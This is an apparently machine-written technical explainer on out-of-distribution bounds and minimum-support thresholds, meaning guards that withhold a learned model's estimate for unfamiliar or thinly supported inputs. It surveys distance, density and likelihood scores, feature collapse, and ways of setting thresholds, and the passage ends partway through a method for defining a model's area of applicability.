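# Out-of-distribution bounds and minimum-support thresholds: deciding when a learned model's estimate should not be trusted

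## What the two guards do and the terms they use

A learned model is a function fitted to examples. It returns an estimate for any input in the right format, even one unlike anything in its training data, and the estimates for such inputs look the same as all the others. Engineers use two guards to catch these inputs. An out-of-distribution bound (OOD bound) limits how far an input may lie from the training data before the system stops using the model's estimate. A minimum-support threshold, or support floor, sets how much relevant training data an estimate must have before the system uses it. If either condition is not met, the system withholds the estimate. Withholding an estimate for any reason is called abstention. The system then needs a fallback, such as a simpler rule or a person.

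### Why a fitted model answers every query

Fitting a straight line means choosing an intercept a and a slope b. The resulting formula, a + bx, gives a value for every x and does not record where the training examples lay. A neural network that sorts images into classes also returns an answer for every input. Its last step, the softmax, converts raw scores into probabilities that add up to one across the known classes, so some class always gets the highest probability, even when the picture shows none of them. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) describes always returning a prediction as both the main use of such models and a drawback.

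The probability a model gives its answer is a poor warning that the answer should not be trusted. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, trained a classifier on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. It misread only 1.69% of the test digits. When they fed it random noise, it gave its chosen digit an average probability of 91%, compared with 86% when it misread a real digit.

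The low test error doesn't help with the noise either. Test error estimates the average loss, E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], where ℓ is the loss from predicting f(X) when the truth is Y. The average is over the training distribution, the process that produced the examples, so each kind of input counts in proportion to its frequency. If one input in a thousand is unusual and the model gets all such inputs wrong, the error rate rises by only a tenth of a percentage point. Inputs that the process never produces contribute nothing, so a test error of 1.69% is compatible with any behaviour on noise. In *Method and apparatus for pattern mapping system with self-reliability check*, a patent assigned to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Kramer, Leonard and Ungar make the same point about sparse regions inside the training data: a poor fit in one region may barely change a global error measure. A guard therefore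 has to compute something for each individual input.

### A toy training set

Suppose a model has learned from ten examples with one predictor, whose values are −1.5, −1.2, −1.0, −0.8, −0.7, −0.5, −0.4, −0.2, 0.0 and 1.4. The model then receives three queries.

| Query | Value | Distance to nearest training value | Training values within 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.6 | 0.1 | 6 |
| B | 1.3 | 0.1 | 1 |
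| C | 3.0 | 1.6 | 0 |

The third column is a simple OOD score, meaning a number that rises as an input looks less like the training data. The OOD bound is the value of that score above which the system does not use the estimate. With a bound of 0.5, A and B pass and C does not. The last column measures support, the relevant training data behind an estimate, counted here as examples within a set distance. A floor of three lets A through and stops both B and C. (The 0.5 and the three are arbitrary.)

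B is the same distance from its nearest training value as A is, and it lies inside the range of the data, so a check on distance or range would not flag it. But everything the model has learned locally about B comes from the one example at 1.4. If that example was a typing error or a rare exception, no nearby example would correct it, since the next training value is 1.3 away.

In this example the floor also stops everything the bound stops, but the bound is still useful because builders often count support by group instead of by distance. Suppose a hospital model has 4,000 training records for women in their sixties. A bound on the measurements would exclude a new patient from that group whose blood potassium is far outside the range in those records, even though she passes the floor.

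"Support" has a different meaning in mathematics, where it is the region of values a distribution can produce. A value can lie in that region even when there are no examples near it. If the ten values came from a normal distribution, 3.0 is within its mathematical support because a normal distribution can produce any number, but the count of examples near 3.0 is zero.

### Unfamiliar, thinly covered or ambiguous

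C is unfamiliar, and B has too little data near it. Disagreement among nearby examples is another reason to withhold an estimate, and neither column of the table measures it. Suppose each training example has a yes-or-no answer, and of the six examples near A, three are yes and three are no. A is close to the data and well supported, so it passes both guards, but the model can do little better than chance there. More examples of the same kind might only confirm the even split.

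The research literature usually uses two categories, which Hendrickx and colleagues call novelty rejection and ambiguity rejection. Novelty rejection is for inputs too dissimilar to the training examples, and ambiguity rejection is for regions where the model cannot recover the right relationship between input and answer. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) defines novelty rejection as covering regions with "little or no training data", which puts B and C in the same category.

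When building a guard, it is better to distinguish inputs outside the model's intended conditions from those inside them that have few training examples, because the remedies differ. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) illustrates the difference with a traffic-sign detector for a car sold in Europe. A Chinese sign falls outside the conditions the engineers designed for, while a rare European sign falls inside them but appears in only a few training images. More images of the rare sign would fix the second problem, but more European driving data would not fix the first, and somebody has to decide whether the car should handle Chinese signs at all. The paper also describes a sign that the model failed to learn because the engineers tuned its training settings for the best overall score. Both guards can miss this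 problem because distances and counts taken from the training data cannot reveal a fault in the fitting.

Statisticians describe much of this with two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity that more data of the same kind would not remove, like the even split at A. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data or knowledge, and more data would reduce it, as at B and C. *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know* (Ruggieri and Pugnana, 2025) matches ambiguity rejection to aleatoric uncertainty and novelty rejection to the part of epistemic uncertainty that concerns how well the data determine the model's parameters.

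The match is rough because Hendrickx and colleagues also count as ambiguity the errors of a model that is too simple for its task, such as a straight boundary drawn through a curved pattern, whereas Ruggieri and Pugnana treat the choice of model structure as epistemic. The split also depends on which features the model is given. If a second measurement separated the yes cases near A from the no cases, the coin toss would disappear. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, therefore call the split a modelling convention, not a property of the data, because the same variability can carry either label depending on the model class and the features.

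### Covariate shift and semantic shift

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different process than the training data. The two processes can differ in more than one way.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes between training and use, but the distribution of correct answers for a given input, P(Y | X), does not. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and deployed at night, when the categories may all be familiar but accuracy may drop. A blurred camera or heavier fog than the designers expected has a similar effect. Under semantic shift, the model receives kinds of input for which it has no correct answer to give. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) gives the example of a system that encounters a bicycle when "bicycle" is not among its categories, so any category it chooses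 is wrong.

Researchers disagree about whether a guard should react to both semantic shift and covariate shift. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) write in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* that most work on OOD detection looks only for semantic shift, because people generally want a model to cope with covariate shift and keep answering. They make an exception for high-risk uses such as medical images, where a conservative model should reject anything that departs from the training distribution. A guard that flags every night-time photograph could therefore be right for one product and ruin another, so the builder has to decide which shifts to flag before choosing a score.

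Whether an input is OOD depends on where it came from, which a guard cannot observe. If a broken sensor returns −0.6, that reading is OOD by definition, but no score computed from the value alone can distinguish it from query A. Some error is therefore unavoidable, and the practical question is how much and what kind.

### Measuring a guard

The false-alarm rate is the share of in-distribution inputs that a guard wrongly flags. The miss rate is the share of inputs it should flag that it lets through. Moving a threshold to lower one rate raises the other. In the toy set, if 1.4 had been a query instead of a training example, its nearest neighbour would have been 0.0, and a bound of 0.5 would have wrongly flagged it. A bound of 1.5 would accept it, but would also accept a query at −2.8, which is 1.3 below the lowest training value. Builders usually choose the threshold using a calibration set,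 which consists of held-out examples not used to train the model.

Two further measures describe the whole system, model and guard together. Coverage is the share of inputs on which the system uses the model's estimate. Selective risk is the error rate on those inputs. Ruggieri and Pugnana write them with a selection function g(x), equal to 1 when the system uses the estimate and 0 when it withholds it:

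coverage = E[g(X)]

selective risk = E[ℓ(f(X), Y) · g(X)] / E[g(X)]

If a system receives 1,000 queries and answers 900, 18 of them incorrectly, its coverage is 90% and its selective risk is 2%. Neither figure is very informative without the other, because a system can reach a very low selective risk by answering only the easiest few queries.

Papers on OOD detection mostly report two summary measures of the score itself. One is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a random OOD input scores higher than a random in-distribution one. Calculating it doesn't require choosing a threshold. If four in-distribution inputs score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, and two OOD inputs score 0.4 and 1.0, the OOD input scores higher in seven of the eight possible pairs, so the AUROC is 87.5%. A score no better than chance has an AUROC of 50%, and a perfect one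 has 100%.

FPR95, the false positive rate at 95% true positives, is the share of OOD inputs that a guard accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs. The name causes confusion because papers that report it count in-distribution inputs as the "positives", so a "false positive" is an OOD input that the guard accepted. FPR95 is therefore the guard's miss rate at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

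A detector can have a high AUROC and still have a poor FPR95. In *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) tested a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, against crops from a different photograph collection. The baseline score had an AUROC of 95.3% but an FPR95 of 34.7%, so about a third of the foreign images were accepted. Their method, ODIN, raised the AUROC by less than four points, to 99.1%, and cut the FPR95 to 4.3%. FPR95 is the more useful measure for a guard that runs at a fixed threshold.

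Even 4.3% makes the guard look better than it is if OOD inputs are rare, since neither measure depends on how common they are. If 100 of 10,000 inputs are OOD, the guard catches about 96 of them at these rates. It also flags 5% of the other 9,900, which is 495, so roughly five in six alarms are false.

### Where the guards came from

The idea of letting a machine decline to answer dates back at least to Chow (1957), which treated character recognition as statistical inference and gave separate weights to errors, rejections and correct readings, so that rejecting an unclear character could be preferable to guessing. Chow assumed that the statistics of the characters and the noise were known, so the reject option handled ambiguous characters but not symbols from another alphabet. Later work on novelty detection addressed such unfamiliar inputs. Bishop (1994), in *Novelty Detection and Neural-Network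 Validation*, identified novel inputs as an important source of error in neural networks in routine industrial use, and studied how the reliability of the outputs varied with the novelty of the input. Roberts and Tarassenko (1994), in *A Probabilistic Resource Allocating Network for Novelty Detection*, modelled "normal" states of a medical signal and used departures from them to detect epileptic seizures. The patent by Kramer and colleagues describes a minimum-support threshold, though not by that name: the system flags an estimate as extrapolation when the local density of training points falls below a threshold. Chemists who predict a compound's properties from its structure use the term applicability domain for the range of compounds on which they consider a model's predictions reliable, typically those similar enough to the compounds in its training set.

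The deep-learning branch starts with Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline, posted in 2016 and published at a conference in 2017. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits them with coining "out-of-distribution detection" and with making evaluation easier by reusing existing datasets as the foreign inputs. Their score was the highest softmax probability. That number is misleading on its own, as the 91% on noise shows, but it tends to be lower for foreign inputs than for familiar ones, so it can rank them. How well it ranks them depends heavily on which inputs are compared. In separating handwritten digits from one kind of noise, it reached an AUROC of 99%. For a grammar tagger trained on newspaper text and tested on weblogs, whose style is fairly close to newspaper prose, the AUROC was 61%, not far above chance.

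## Measuring how far an input lies from the training data

Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline takes its OOD score from the model's output. Other scores compare the input itself with the training data, either in its raw form or as the network represents it internally. They differ over what counts as far. These are the values that the common ones give for the three queries in the toy set, A at −0.6, B at 1.3 and C at 3.0:

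| Score | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range box or convex hull | inside | inside | outside |
| Leverage | 0.10 | 0.65 | 2.19 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.14 | 2.22 | 4.34 |
| Distance to the nearest example | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.6 |
| Distance to the third-nearest example | 0.2 | 1.5 | 3.2 |
| Kernel density (bandwidth 0.5) | 0.51 | 0.08 | 0.0005 |

A low density indicates an unfamiliar input, so the OOD score in the last row is the negative of the density. Every score places C furthest from the data, but the scores give conflicting results for B.

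### Range boxes and convex hulls

A range box stores the lowest and highest training value of each predictor and flags an input that falls outside any of these ranges. Model builders still use this method. *Development of a QSAR model for predicting PPARα activation by PFAS*, which uses the structure of industrial chemicals to estimate how they act on a human receptor, combines a range box with a limit on leverage.

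Sahigara, Mansouri and colleagues (2012), in *Comparison of Different Approaches to Define the Applicability Domain of QSAR Models*, point out that the box cannot detect empty regions inside the ranges and ignores correlation between predictors. If the training data cover heights from 150 to 195 cm and weights from 45 to 120 kg, a person of 195 cm and 45 kg still falls inside the box. Rotating the axes to follow the directions in which the data vary most accounts for the correlation but does not detect the empty regions.

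The convex hull is the smallest convex region that contains every training example. In two dimensions it has the outline of a rubber band stretched around the points. An input x lies inside if it is a weighted average of training examples:

x = λ₁x₁ + … + λₙxₙ, with every λᵢ ≥ 0 and λ₁ + … + λₙ = 1

A linear program can check whether such weights exist without constructing the hull. The hull fits the data more tightly than the box but, like the box, can include regions with no training data. In the toy set, a query at 0.7 is inside the hull because it is half of 0.0 plus half of 1.4, yet the nearest training values are 0.7 away on either side.

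### Distance from the centre

Leverage comes from linear regression. With one predictor it is

h(x) = 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

where x̄ is the mean of the n training values. In the toy set the mean is −0.49 and the sum of squares is 5.83, so B has a leverage of 0.1 + 1.79²/5.83, or 0.65. If the true relationship is a straight line with noise of variance σ², the fitted line's value at x has variance σ²h(x). Leverage therefore measures how loosely the data pin the line down at that point. With several predictors the formula becomes xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x, where X is the table of training inputs. A common warning level, three times the average leverage, is 0.6 here, and B exceeds it.

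The Mahalanobis distance uses the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of the training inputs:

D(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

With one predictor, the Mahalanobis distance D is the number of standard deviations from the mean. It carries the same information as leverage, since h = 1/n + D²/(n − 1) for a regression with an intercept. With several predictors, the covariance matrix also accounts for the correlations between them. Suppose two predictors each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, with a correlation of 0.9. The inputs (1.5, 1.5) and (1.5, −1.5) are equally far from the mean in ordinary distance, but their Mahalanobis distances are 1.5 and 6.7. The second is larger because the data almost never combine a high value of one predictor with a low value of the other, as with the tall, light person whom the range box accepts.

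Both scores assume that the training data form a single cluster around their mean. The query at 0.7 has a leverage of 0.34, about half of B's, although it sits in the middle of the widest gap in the data. If the data formed two clusters of equal size with nothing between them, the point midway between them would have the lowest leverage of all. For classifiers, builders reduce this problem by computing a separate mean for each class and using the distance to the nearest one.

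Outliers in the training data also distort the score. The example at 1.4 raises the toy set's standard deviation from 0.48 to 0.80 and shifts the mean towards 1.4. Without it, B's Mahalanobis distance would be 4.1 instead of 2.2.

### Distance to the nearest examples

The nearest-neighbour score is the distance from x to its k-th nearest training example. It makes no assumption about the shape of the data, so it works even when the data has gaps. With k = 1, the score is 0.7 for the query at 0.7 and 0.1 for B, whereas leverage is higher for B.

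The two scores rank the points differently because they rest on different assumptions about how a model learns. Leverage suits a straight-line fit, which uses all ten examples for every estimate. The line is therefore well determined at 0.7, between the main group and the outlier, and poorly determined out at B. Nearest-neighbour distance suits a model that learns mostly from nearby examples. Such a model has an example close to B but none close to 0.7. It is a mistake to use leverage for a flexible model just because the formula is convenient.

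With k = 1, though, the lone example at 1.4 is enough to give B a low score. Raising k to 3 moves B's score from 0.1 to 1.5. Requiring the k-th neighbour to lie within a distance r is the same as requiring at least k examples within r, so with larger k the score starts to measure support as well.

Nearest-neighbour distance also depends on the choice of units. Recording a length in millimetres instead of metres multiplies its contribution to the distance by a thousand, while leverage and Mahalanobis distance stay the same. Builders usually rescale the predictors first. In neural networks, extreme training examples also tend to make familiar inputs look too foreign under distance-based scores, as Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They proposed pulling the extreme features in to a boundary before measuring distances.

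### Kernel density

A kernel density estimate places a small bump on every training example and adds the bumps up:

p(x) = (1/nb) Σ φ((x − xᵢ)/b)

Here φ is the standard normal curve and b, the bandwidth, sets the width of each bump. The estimate can follow data of any shape and detects gaps within it. At b = 0.5, A has about six times the density of B, close to the ratio of their neighbour counts.

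The bandwidth can change which query looks less familiar. With a bandwidth of 0.5, the query at 0.7 has a density of 0.090 and B has 0.082, so B looks slightly less familiar. With a bandwidth of 0.3, the densities are 0.019 and 0.126, and the order reverses. The wider bumps extend into the gap and raise the density there. With more predictors, the bandwidth is harder to choose, because bumps narrow enough to preserve the gaps leave the density close to zero over most of the space.

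### The scores on real compounds

Sahigara, Ballabio and colleagues (2013), in *Defining a novel k-nearest neighbours approach to assess the applicability domain*, applied these scores to one model. The model uses five descriptors of a chemical's structure to predict how strongly the chemical builds up in living things. It was trained on 378 compounds and tested on 95. They measured accuracy with Q², which is 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the variance of the training answers. For the distance scores in the table, they set the cut-off so that 95% of training compounds passed.

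| Score | Compounds flagged | Q² on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Range box | 0 | 0.797 |
| Convex hull | 22 | 0.789 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 6 | 0.791 |
| Average distance to five nearest | 8 | 0.797 |
| Kernel density, bandwidth 0.46 | 10 | 0.794 |
| Kernel density, bandwidth 0.24 | 29 | 0.831 |

Q² on all 95 compounds was 0.797, so restricting the test set to compounds inside the hull lowered it slightly. The 22 compounds the hull excluded had smaller errors, on average, than the ones it kept. The same holds for the Mahalanobis distance and the wider kernel. Six compounds had errors of more than two standard units. The Mahalanobis distance flagged none of them, the nearest-neighbour score one, the hull two and the narrow kernel four, but the narrow kernel flagged nearly a third of the whole test set.

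Ninety-five compounds are too few to rank the methods, but the results show that distance and error can be loosely related, even with only five predictors. A compound close to the training data can still have a large error if the model fits poorly or the laboratory measurement is wrong.

### The convex hull in high dimension

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, define extrapolation as predicting outside the convex hull of the training data, and argue that above about 100 dimensions practically every new input is outside it. An input is outside if it is more extreme than every training example in even one direction, and each added dimension supplies more directions. For points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions, they cite a theorem that puts the threshold at about 2^(d/2)/d examples. With fewer than that, a new point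 is almost surely outside the hull once d is large. At d = 100 the threshold is about 11 trillion examples, which seems to threaten the whole approach of judging inputs by their distance from the training data.

They found the same pattern in real images. They took the 512 features that a network trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, computes for each image, and kept 10, 20 or 30 at random. The share of test photographs inside the hull of the training photographs was 90% with 10 features, 26% with 20 and 1% with 30. Since such networks classify new photographs well, lying outside the hull can't be a useful sign of error. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) points out that the hull is even less useful when there are more dimensions than examples, because it is then flat, like a sheet of paper in a room, and a new point will almost never lie exactly on it.

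Researchers who replied defended distance as the measure and gave up on hull membership. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, studied small networks that classify digits and photographs, each with 128 features in its last hidden layer. A second network could compress these features to eight numbers, sometimes four, without reducing classification accuracy. In that compressed space, nearly all test images were inside the hull. With sixteen numbers only about half were, so hull membership and distance could be compared directly as predictors of a correct answer. Distance to the nearest training example accounted for most of the predictive power, and hull membership helped in only some set-ups.

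Balestriero and colleagues had already warned that compressing data can make points look like interpolations when they aren't. No corner of a high-dimensional cube lies inside the convex hull of the others, yet when they used eight popular methods to plot such corners in two dimensions, many appeared to be inside. Bonnasse-Gahot answers that the networks stayed accurate after the compression, so the discarded dimensions can't have mattered much for the task.

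That answer does not carry over to every model. Zeni, Anelli and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the robust extrapolation of high-dimensional machine learning potentials*, looked at models that predict the energy of a group of atoms and the forces on them. In the two directions of greatest variation, all test points lay inside the hull. With ten to twenty directions almost none did, and the models needed those extra directions to reach their best accuracy. So here the accurate predictions really were outside the hull. Zeni and colleagues then estimated the training density at each test point as

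ρ(x) = (k − 1)/(M·V)

where M is the number of training examples and V is the volume of the ball that reaches to the k-th nearest one. Average force errors rose as this density fell. The strength of the relationship varied with the material and with the way they turned atoms into numbers.

The objection therefore rules out the hull as a score in high dimension. Distance and density remain usable if the space is a sensible one, but they measure error only indirectly. *Can Synthetic Data Improve Symbolic Regression Extrapolation Performance?* (2025) found on one engineering dataset that errors grew both as kernel density fell and as inputs moved away from the centre of the data. However, *Into the danger zone* (2026) proves that for some classes of very smooth functions, the error of a learned approximation keeps shrinking as the data grow, even when the test inputs come from far outside the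 training range. A tight bound on such a function throws away good estimates, but few builders know that their target function is that smooth.

### Likelihood under a generative model

A generative model learns the distribution of the inputs, and many can assign a density to any new input. Flagging low-density inputs is appealing because it requires no choice of neighbours or bandwidth, but *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) showed that it can fail completely.

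Researchers trained Glow, a generative model that computes exact densities, on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of animals and vehicles. They then tested it on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower figure means a higher likelihood. Unseen CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.464 and the house numbers 2.389. With 3,072 values in each image, the house numbers' advantage comes to about 3,300 bits per image. Images of a single flat colour had the highest likelihood of all, at 0.589 bits per dimension. A guard that flagged low likelihood would therefore have accepted the house numbers and rejected photographs like those in the training data.

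Two other kinds of generative model did the same, and so did Glow when it was trained on pictures of clothing and tested on handwritten digits. Averaging five separately trained models made almost no difference. But a Glow model trained on house numbers does not give CIFAR-10 images a higher likelihood than house numbers, so the effect runs in only one direction.

Nalisnick and colleagues explain this by the spread of the pixel values. The two photograph sets have roughly the same average pixel values, but the house numbers vary less around them. If two sets have the same mean and the model's log-density curves downwards away from it, the set with less spread gets the higher average likelihood. In symbols,

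E_q[log p] − E_train[log p] ≈ ½ Tr{∇² log p · (Σ_q − Σ_train)}

where q is the unfamiliar set and the two Σ are covariance matrices. The second derivative is negative and so is the difference in spread, which makes the product positive. The explanation also yields a prediction that they confirmed: turning images greyer, which shrinks their variance, raises their likelihood. They derived the result from a rough approximation and for a restricted version of Glow, so it is a good account of these image pairs and not a general theory.

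A simpler case shows how an input can have high density without resembling the training data. A standard normal distribution in 3,072 dimensions has its highest density at the origin, which corresponds to an all-zero input, but nearly every sample from it lies about 55 units away. Density is probability per unit of volume, and there is so little volume near the origin that samples almost never fall there.

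*Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that accepts an input only if it has a high density and a non-negligible amount of probability around it. The method estimates that amount from the local intrinsic dimension, which is the number of directions in which the model's data can vary near the input. Other work separates the likelihood of the object from that of the background, with promising results on selected datasets.

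### Choosing the space

Measuring distance between raw inputs works for a handful of well-chosen predictors but fails for images. With 1,000 independent predictors of standard deviation 1, two typical inputs are about 44.7 apart, give or take 1. If one predictor in a new input is five standard deviations from its mean, the typical distance rises only to 45.0, so ordinary variation in the other 999 predictors hides a serious abnormality.

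Weighting each predictor by its importance to the model reduces the clutter:

d(x, xᵢ) = √[Σⱼ wⱼ(xⱼ − xᵢⱼ)²]

The weights wⱼ might come from the coefficients of a regression or from how much shuffling each predictor's values raises the error. They also determine which abnormalities the guard can detect. *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with two predictors drawn from a standard normal distribution, where the answer depends only on the sign of the first. If the model then receives (1, 1000), equal weights place this input about 1,000 away from every training example, while weights of 1 and 0 make it look ordinary because they ignore the second predictor.

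Whether a guard should flag the input depends on what the second predictor is. A guard should let the input through if that predictor is irrelevant to the outcome, such as the surface temperature of a distant planet. But if it is a medical measurement, a value 1,000 standard deviations away probably means a broken instrument or a very sick patient, and somebody should look at it. The training data can't be used to tell these cases apart, because the second predictor made no difference in them. For a small model, a sensible compromise is to use the weighted distance and keep a range box on every predictor, including those with no weight.

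A neural network's last hidden layer provides a third space for measuring distance. It turns an image into a list of features, often a few hundred numbers, and images of the same class lie close together in this space. Distances there are far more meaningful than distances between pixels. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) compared large pretrained vision models and found that how well Mahalanobis scores worked depended strongly on which model supplied the features and how they were normalised. It also proposes a way to choose the normalisation using only in-distribution data, which is useful because builders seldom have a representative sample of the out-of-distribution inputs their model will receive.

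### Feature collapse

A classifier is trained only to separate its known classes, so differences that don't help with this can disappear from its features, just as the second predictor dropped out of the weighted distance. An unfamiliar input may then have the same features as a familiar one, and no distance or density computed from those features can tell them apart. Van Amersfoort and colleagues named this feature collapse.

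They proposed a network called DUQ (deterministic uncertainty quantification). It keeps a centre e_c for each class and scores an input against it with

K_c(x) = exp(−‖W_c f(x) − e_c‖² / 2mσ²)

where f(x) is the feature vector, W_c a learned matrix, m the length of the centre and σ a length scale. An input far from every centre has low values throughout, so the network can signal that no known class fits. To stop collapse, DUQ adds a penalty to training whenever the sum of the K_c changes too quickly or too slowly as the input changes. Penalising only the fast changes is not enough, since a function that maps every input to the same point changes very slowly indeed. On a two-dimensional test problem, DUQ with the one-sided penalty did much worse.

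Later methods aim at the same property, which mathematicians call a bi-Lipschitz condition:

L₁‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L₂‖x − x′‖

The lower constant L₁ keeps different inputs apart, and the upper constant L₂ stops small changes from producing large jumps. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020) introduced SNGP, which achieves both through spectral normalisation, a rescaling of each layer's weights that limits how far the layer can stretch distances. Many image networks have residual layers, which output x + g(x). If g stretches distances by a factor of at most α < 1, the whole layer scales them by a factor between 1 − α and 1 + α, so it cannot merge two inputs. SNGP then replaces the output layer with an approximate Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data. *Deep Deterministic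 Uncertainty* (2021) kept the ordinary output layer and fitted one normal distribution per class to the features after training. Its method, DDU, uses density under these distributions as the OOD score, with low density indicating an OOD input.

These guarantees are weaker than they look. With ten residual layers and α = 0.5, distances can still shrink by a factor of about 1,000. SNGP also did not account for batch normalisation, a standard step that rescales features during training, and *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) found that this step alone could stretch distances by a factor of up to about 12. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports that training with DUQ's penalty failed to reach reasonable quality on larger image sets until spectral normalisation replaced the penalty.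 Van Amersfoort and colleagues called their explanation of why the penalty works speculative, because a network could in principle satisfy it and still collapse in some directions.

*On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) raises a deeper difficulty. The condition preserves distances between raw inputs, but nobody knows a good way to measure distance between raw images. Shifting a photograph by one pixel changes thousands of values without changing what it shows. A network that preserved pixel distances would bring back the problem that its features were meant to solve.

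### What recent work found about collapse

Despite these doubts, the methods work fairly well on the usual benchmarks. Gillis and Trappenberg rate DUQ, DDU and a related method in the top tier for OOD detection, with much less computation than training several networks. Recent experiments suggest that the quality of the features matters more than the constraint. *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles* (2026) trained a small network on five classes of CIFAR-10, with and without spectral normalisation and residual connections. Adding them raised the AUROC of one ensemble score from 54% to 63% on house numbers. For a score computed from the features without labels, they raised the AUROC on the other five CIFAR-10 classes only from 46% to 51%, which is about chance. That score still ranked house numbers as more familiar than images from the training classes.

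Much of the recent work connects feature collapse to neural collapse, in which the features of each class shrink towards a single point late in training. With C classes, these points span only C − 1 dimensions, so with two classes they lie on a line. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) uses measures of neural collapse to diagnose feature collapse, and offers a remedy that does not require retraining.

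Researchers still disagree about whether tight clusters help or harm OOD detection. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) found that a training term that pulls each class towards its centre made detection worse. It got better results from a Mahalanobis distance on features from several layers, after scaling each feature vector to the same length. It credits that scaling with causing neural collapse early. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) cites the same earlier experiments on scaling as evidence that it partly repairs the damage collapse does. Both papers report that the scaling helps, so a builder can use it before the explanation is settled.

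The problem is worst when all the training data come from one narrow domain, which is common in practice. *Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) explains why. If every training image is an X-ray, knowing that an image is an X-ray doesn't help predict the diagnosis, so a network that keeps only what it needs will discard that information. The paper proves that the loss is total if training compresses the features as far as it can and the features marking the domain are independent of those marking the class. Real networks don't reach this extreme. In the paper's experiments, a guard on a medical model had an FPR95 of 53% on handwritten digits, meaning that it accepted more than half of them, whereas a score with no information would accept 95%.

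Further training a pretrained network on the narrow data did not solve the problem. A ResNet, a common image network, had an FPR95 of 38.9% on images from other domains after such training. Measuring nearest-neighbour distance in the features of an unmodified pretrained network reduced the figure to 0.9%. But this method missed 79.7% of unfamiliar classes from within the domain, because general-purpose features don't capture the fine differences between, say, two diseases.

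Yang, Kar and colleagues therefore use two feature spaces. The first stage measures the distance to the 50th-nearest training image in the network's features before further training, and rejects images from other domains. This prevents obvious errors, such as accepting a digit as an X-ray. The second stage runs an ordinary OOD score in the features of the trained classifier. Only this stage can detect an unfamiliar disease on an ordinary X-ray, and the further-trained ResNet had an FPR95 of 61.8% on unfamiliar classes of that kind.

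## Setting the OOD bound

An OOD score only ranks inputs, so a builder has to choose a bound beyond which the model's estimate is rejected. Papers that report FPR95 use a bound that accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs, but that figure is a convention and may be wrong for a given product. Better options range from rules of thumb with no guarantees to methods that cap the false-alarm rate or are meant to limit the model's error. Stronger guarantees require more data.

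### Rules of thumb

The usual limit on leverage is 3p/n, where n is the number of training examples and p is the number of coefficients in the regression, including the intercept. The leverages of the training examples add up to p, so their average is p/n, and the rule flags anything above three times that average. In the toy set, p is 2 and n is 10, which gives the limit of 0.6 that rules out B and C. The rule would also flag the training example at 1.4, whose leverage is 0.71.

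The multiple of three is arbitrary, and a builder who adds predictors unintentionally loosens the bound. If the predictors follow a normal distribution and n is large, the rule falsely flags about 2.5% of in-distribution inputs with one predictor and about 0.04% with ten, because each added predictor raises the limit on the squared Mahalanobis distance by 3 but raises the average squared distance by only 1.

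Another common rule puts the bound at a percentile of the training scores, often the 95th, as Sahigara and colleagues did for their distance scores. This works with any score, but a 95th-percentile bound flags 5% of the training examples even if the model handles all of them well. The false-alarm rate on new inputs is usually above 5%, because the score has already adapted to the training examples. With nearest-neighbour distance, for example, every training example is its own nearest neighbour at a distance of zero. Leaving each example out while scoring it fixes this, unless a neural network supplies the features. The network has already trained on every example, so the builder needs a calibration set that was kept out of training.

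### The area of applicability

Environmental scientists often train a model on field samples and then use it to fill in a whole map, including regions where nobody took a sample. Meyer and Pebesma (2021), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, proposed marking the part of the map where the model's cross-validation error should still hold, which they call the area of applicability. In cross-validation, the builder divides the training data into parts called folds, trains the model on all but one, tests it on the fold left out, and repeats this for each fold. Their bound comes from the same folds:

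1. Subtract each predictor's mean and divide by its standard deviation.
2. Multiply each predictor by its importance to the model.
3. For each training example, find the distance to the nearest example in a different fold.
4. Divide these distances by the average distance between all pairs of training examples. The result is the dissimilarity index.
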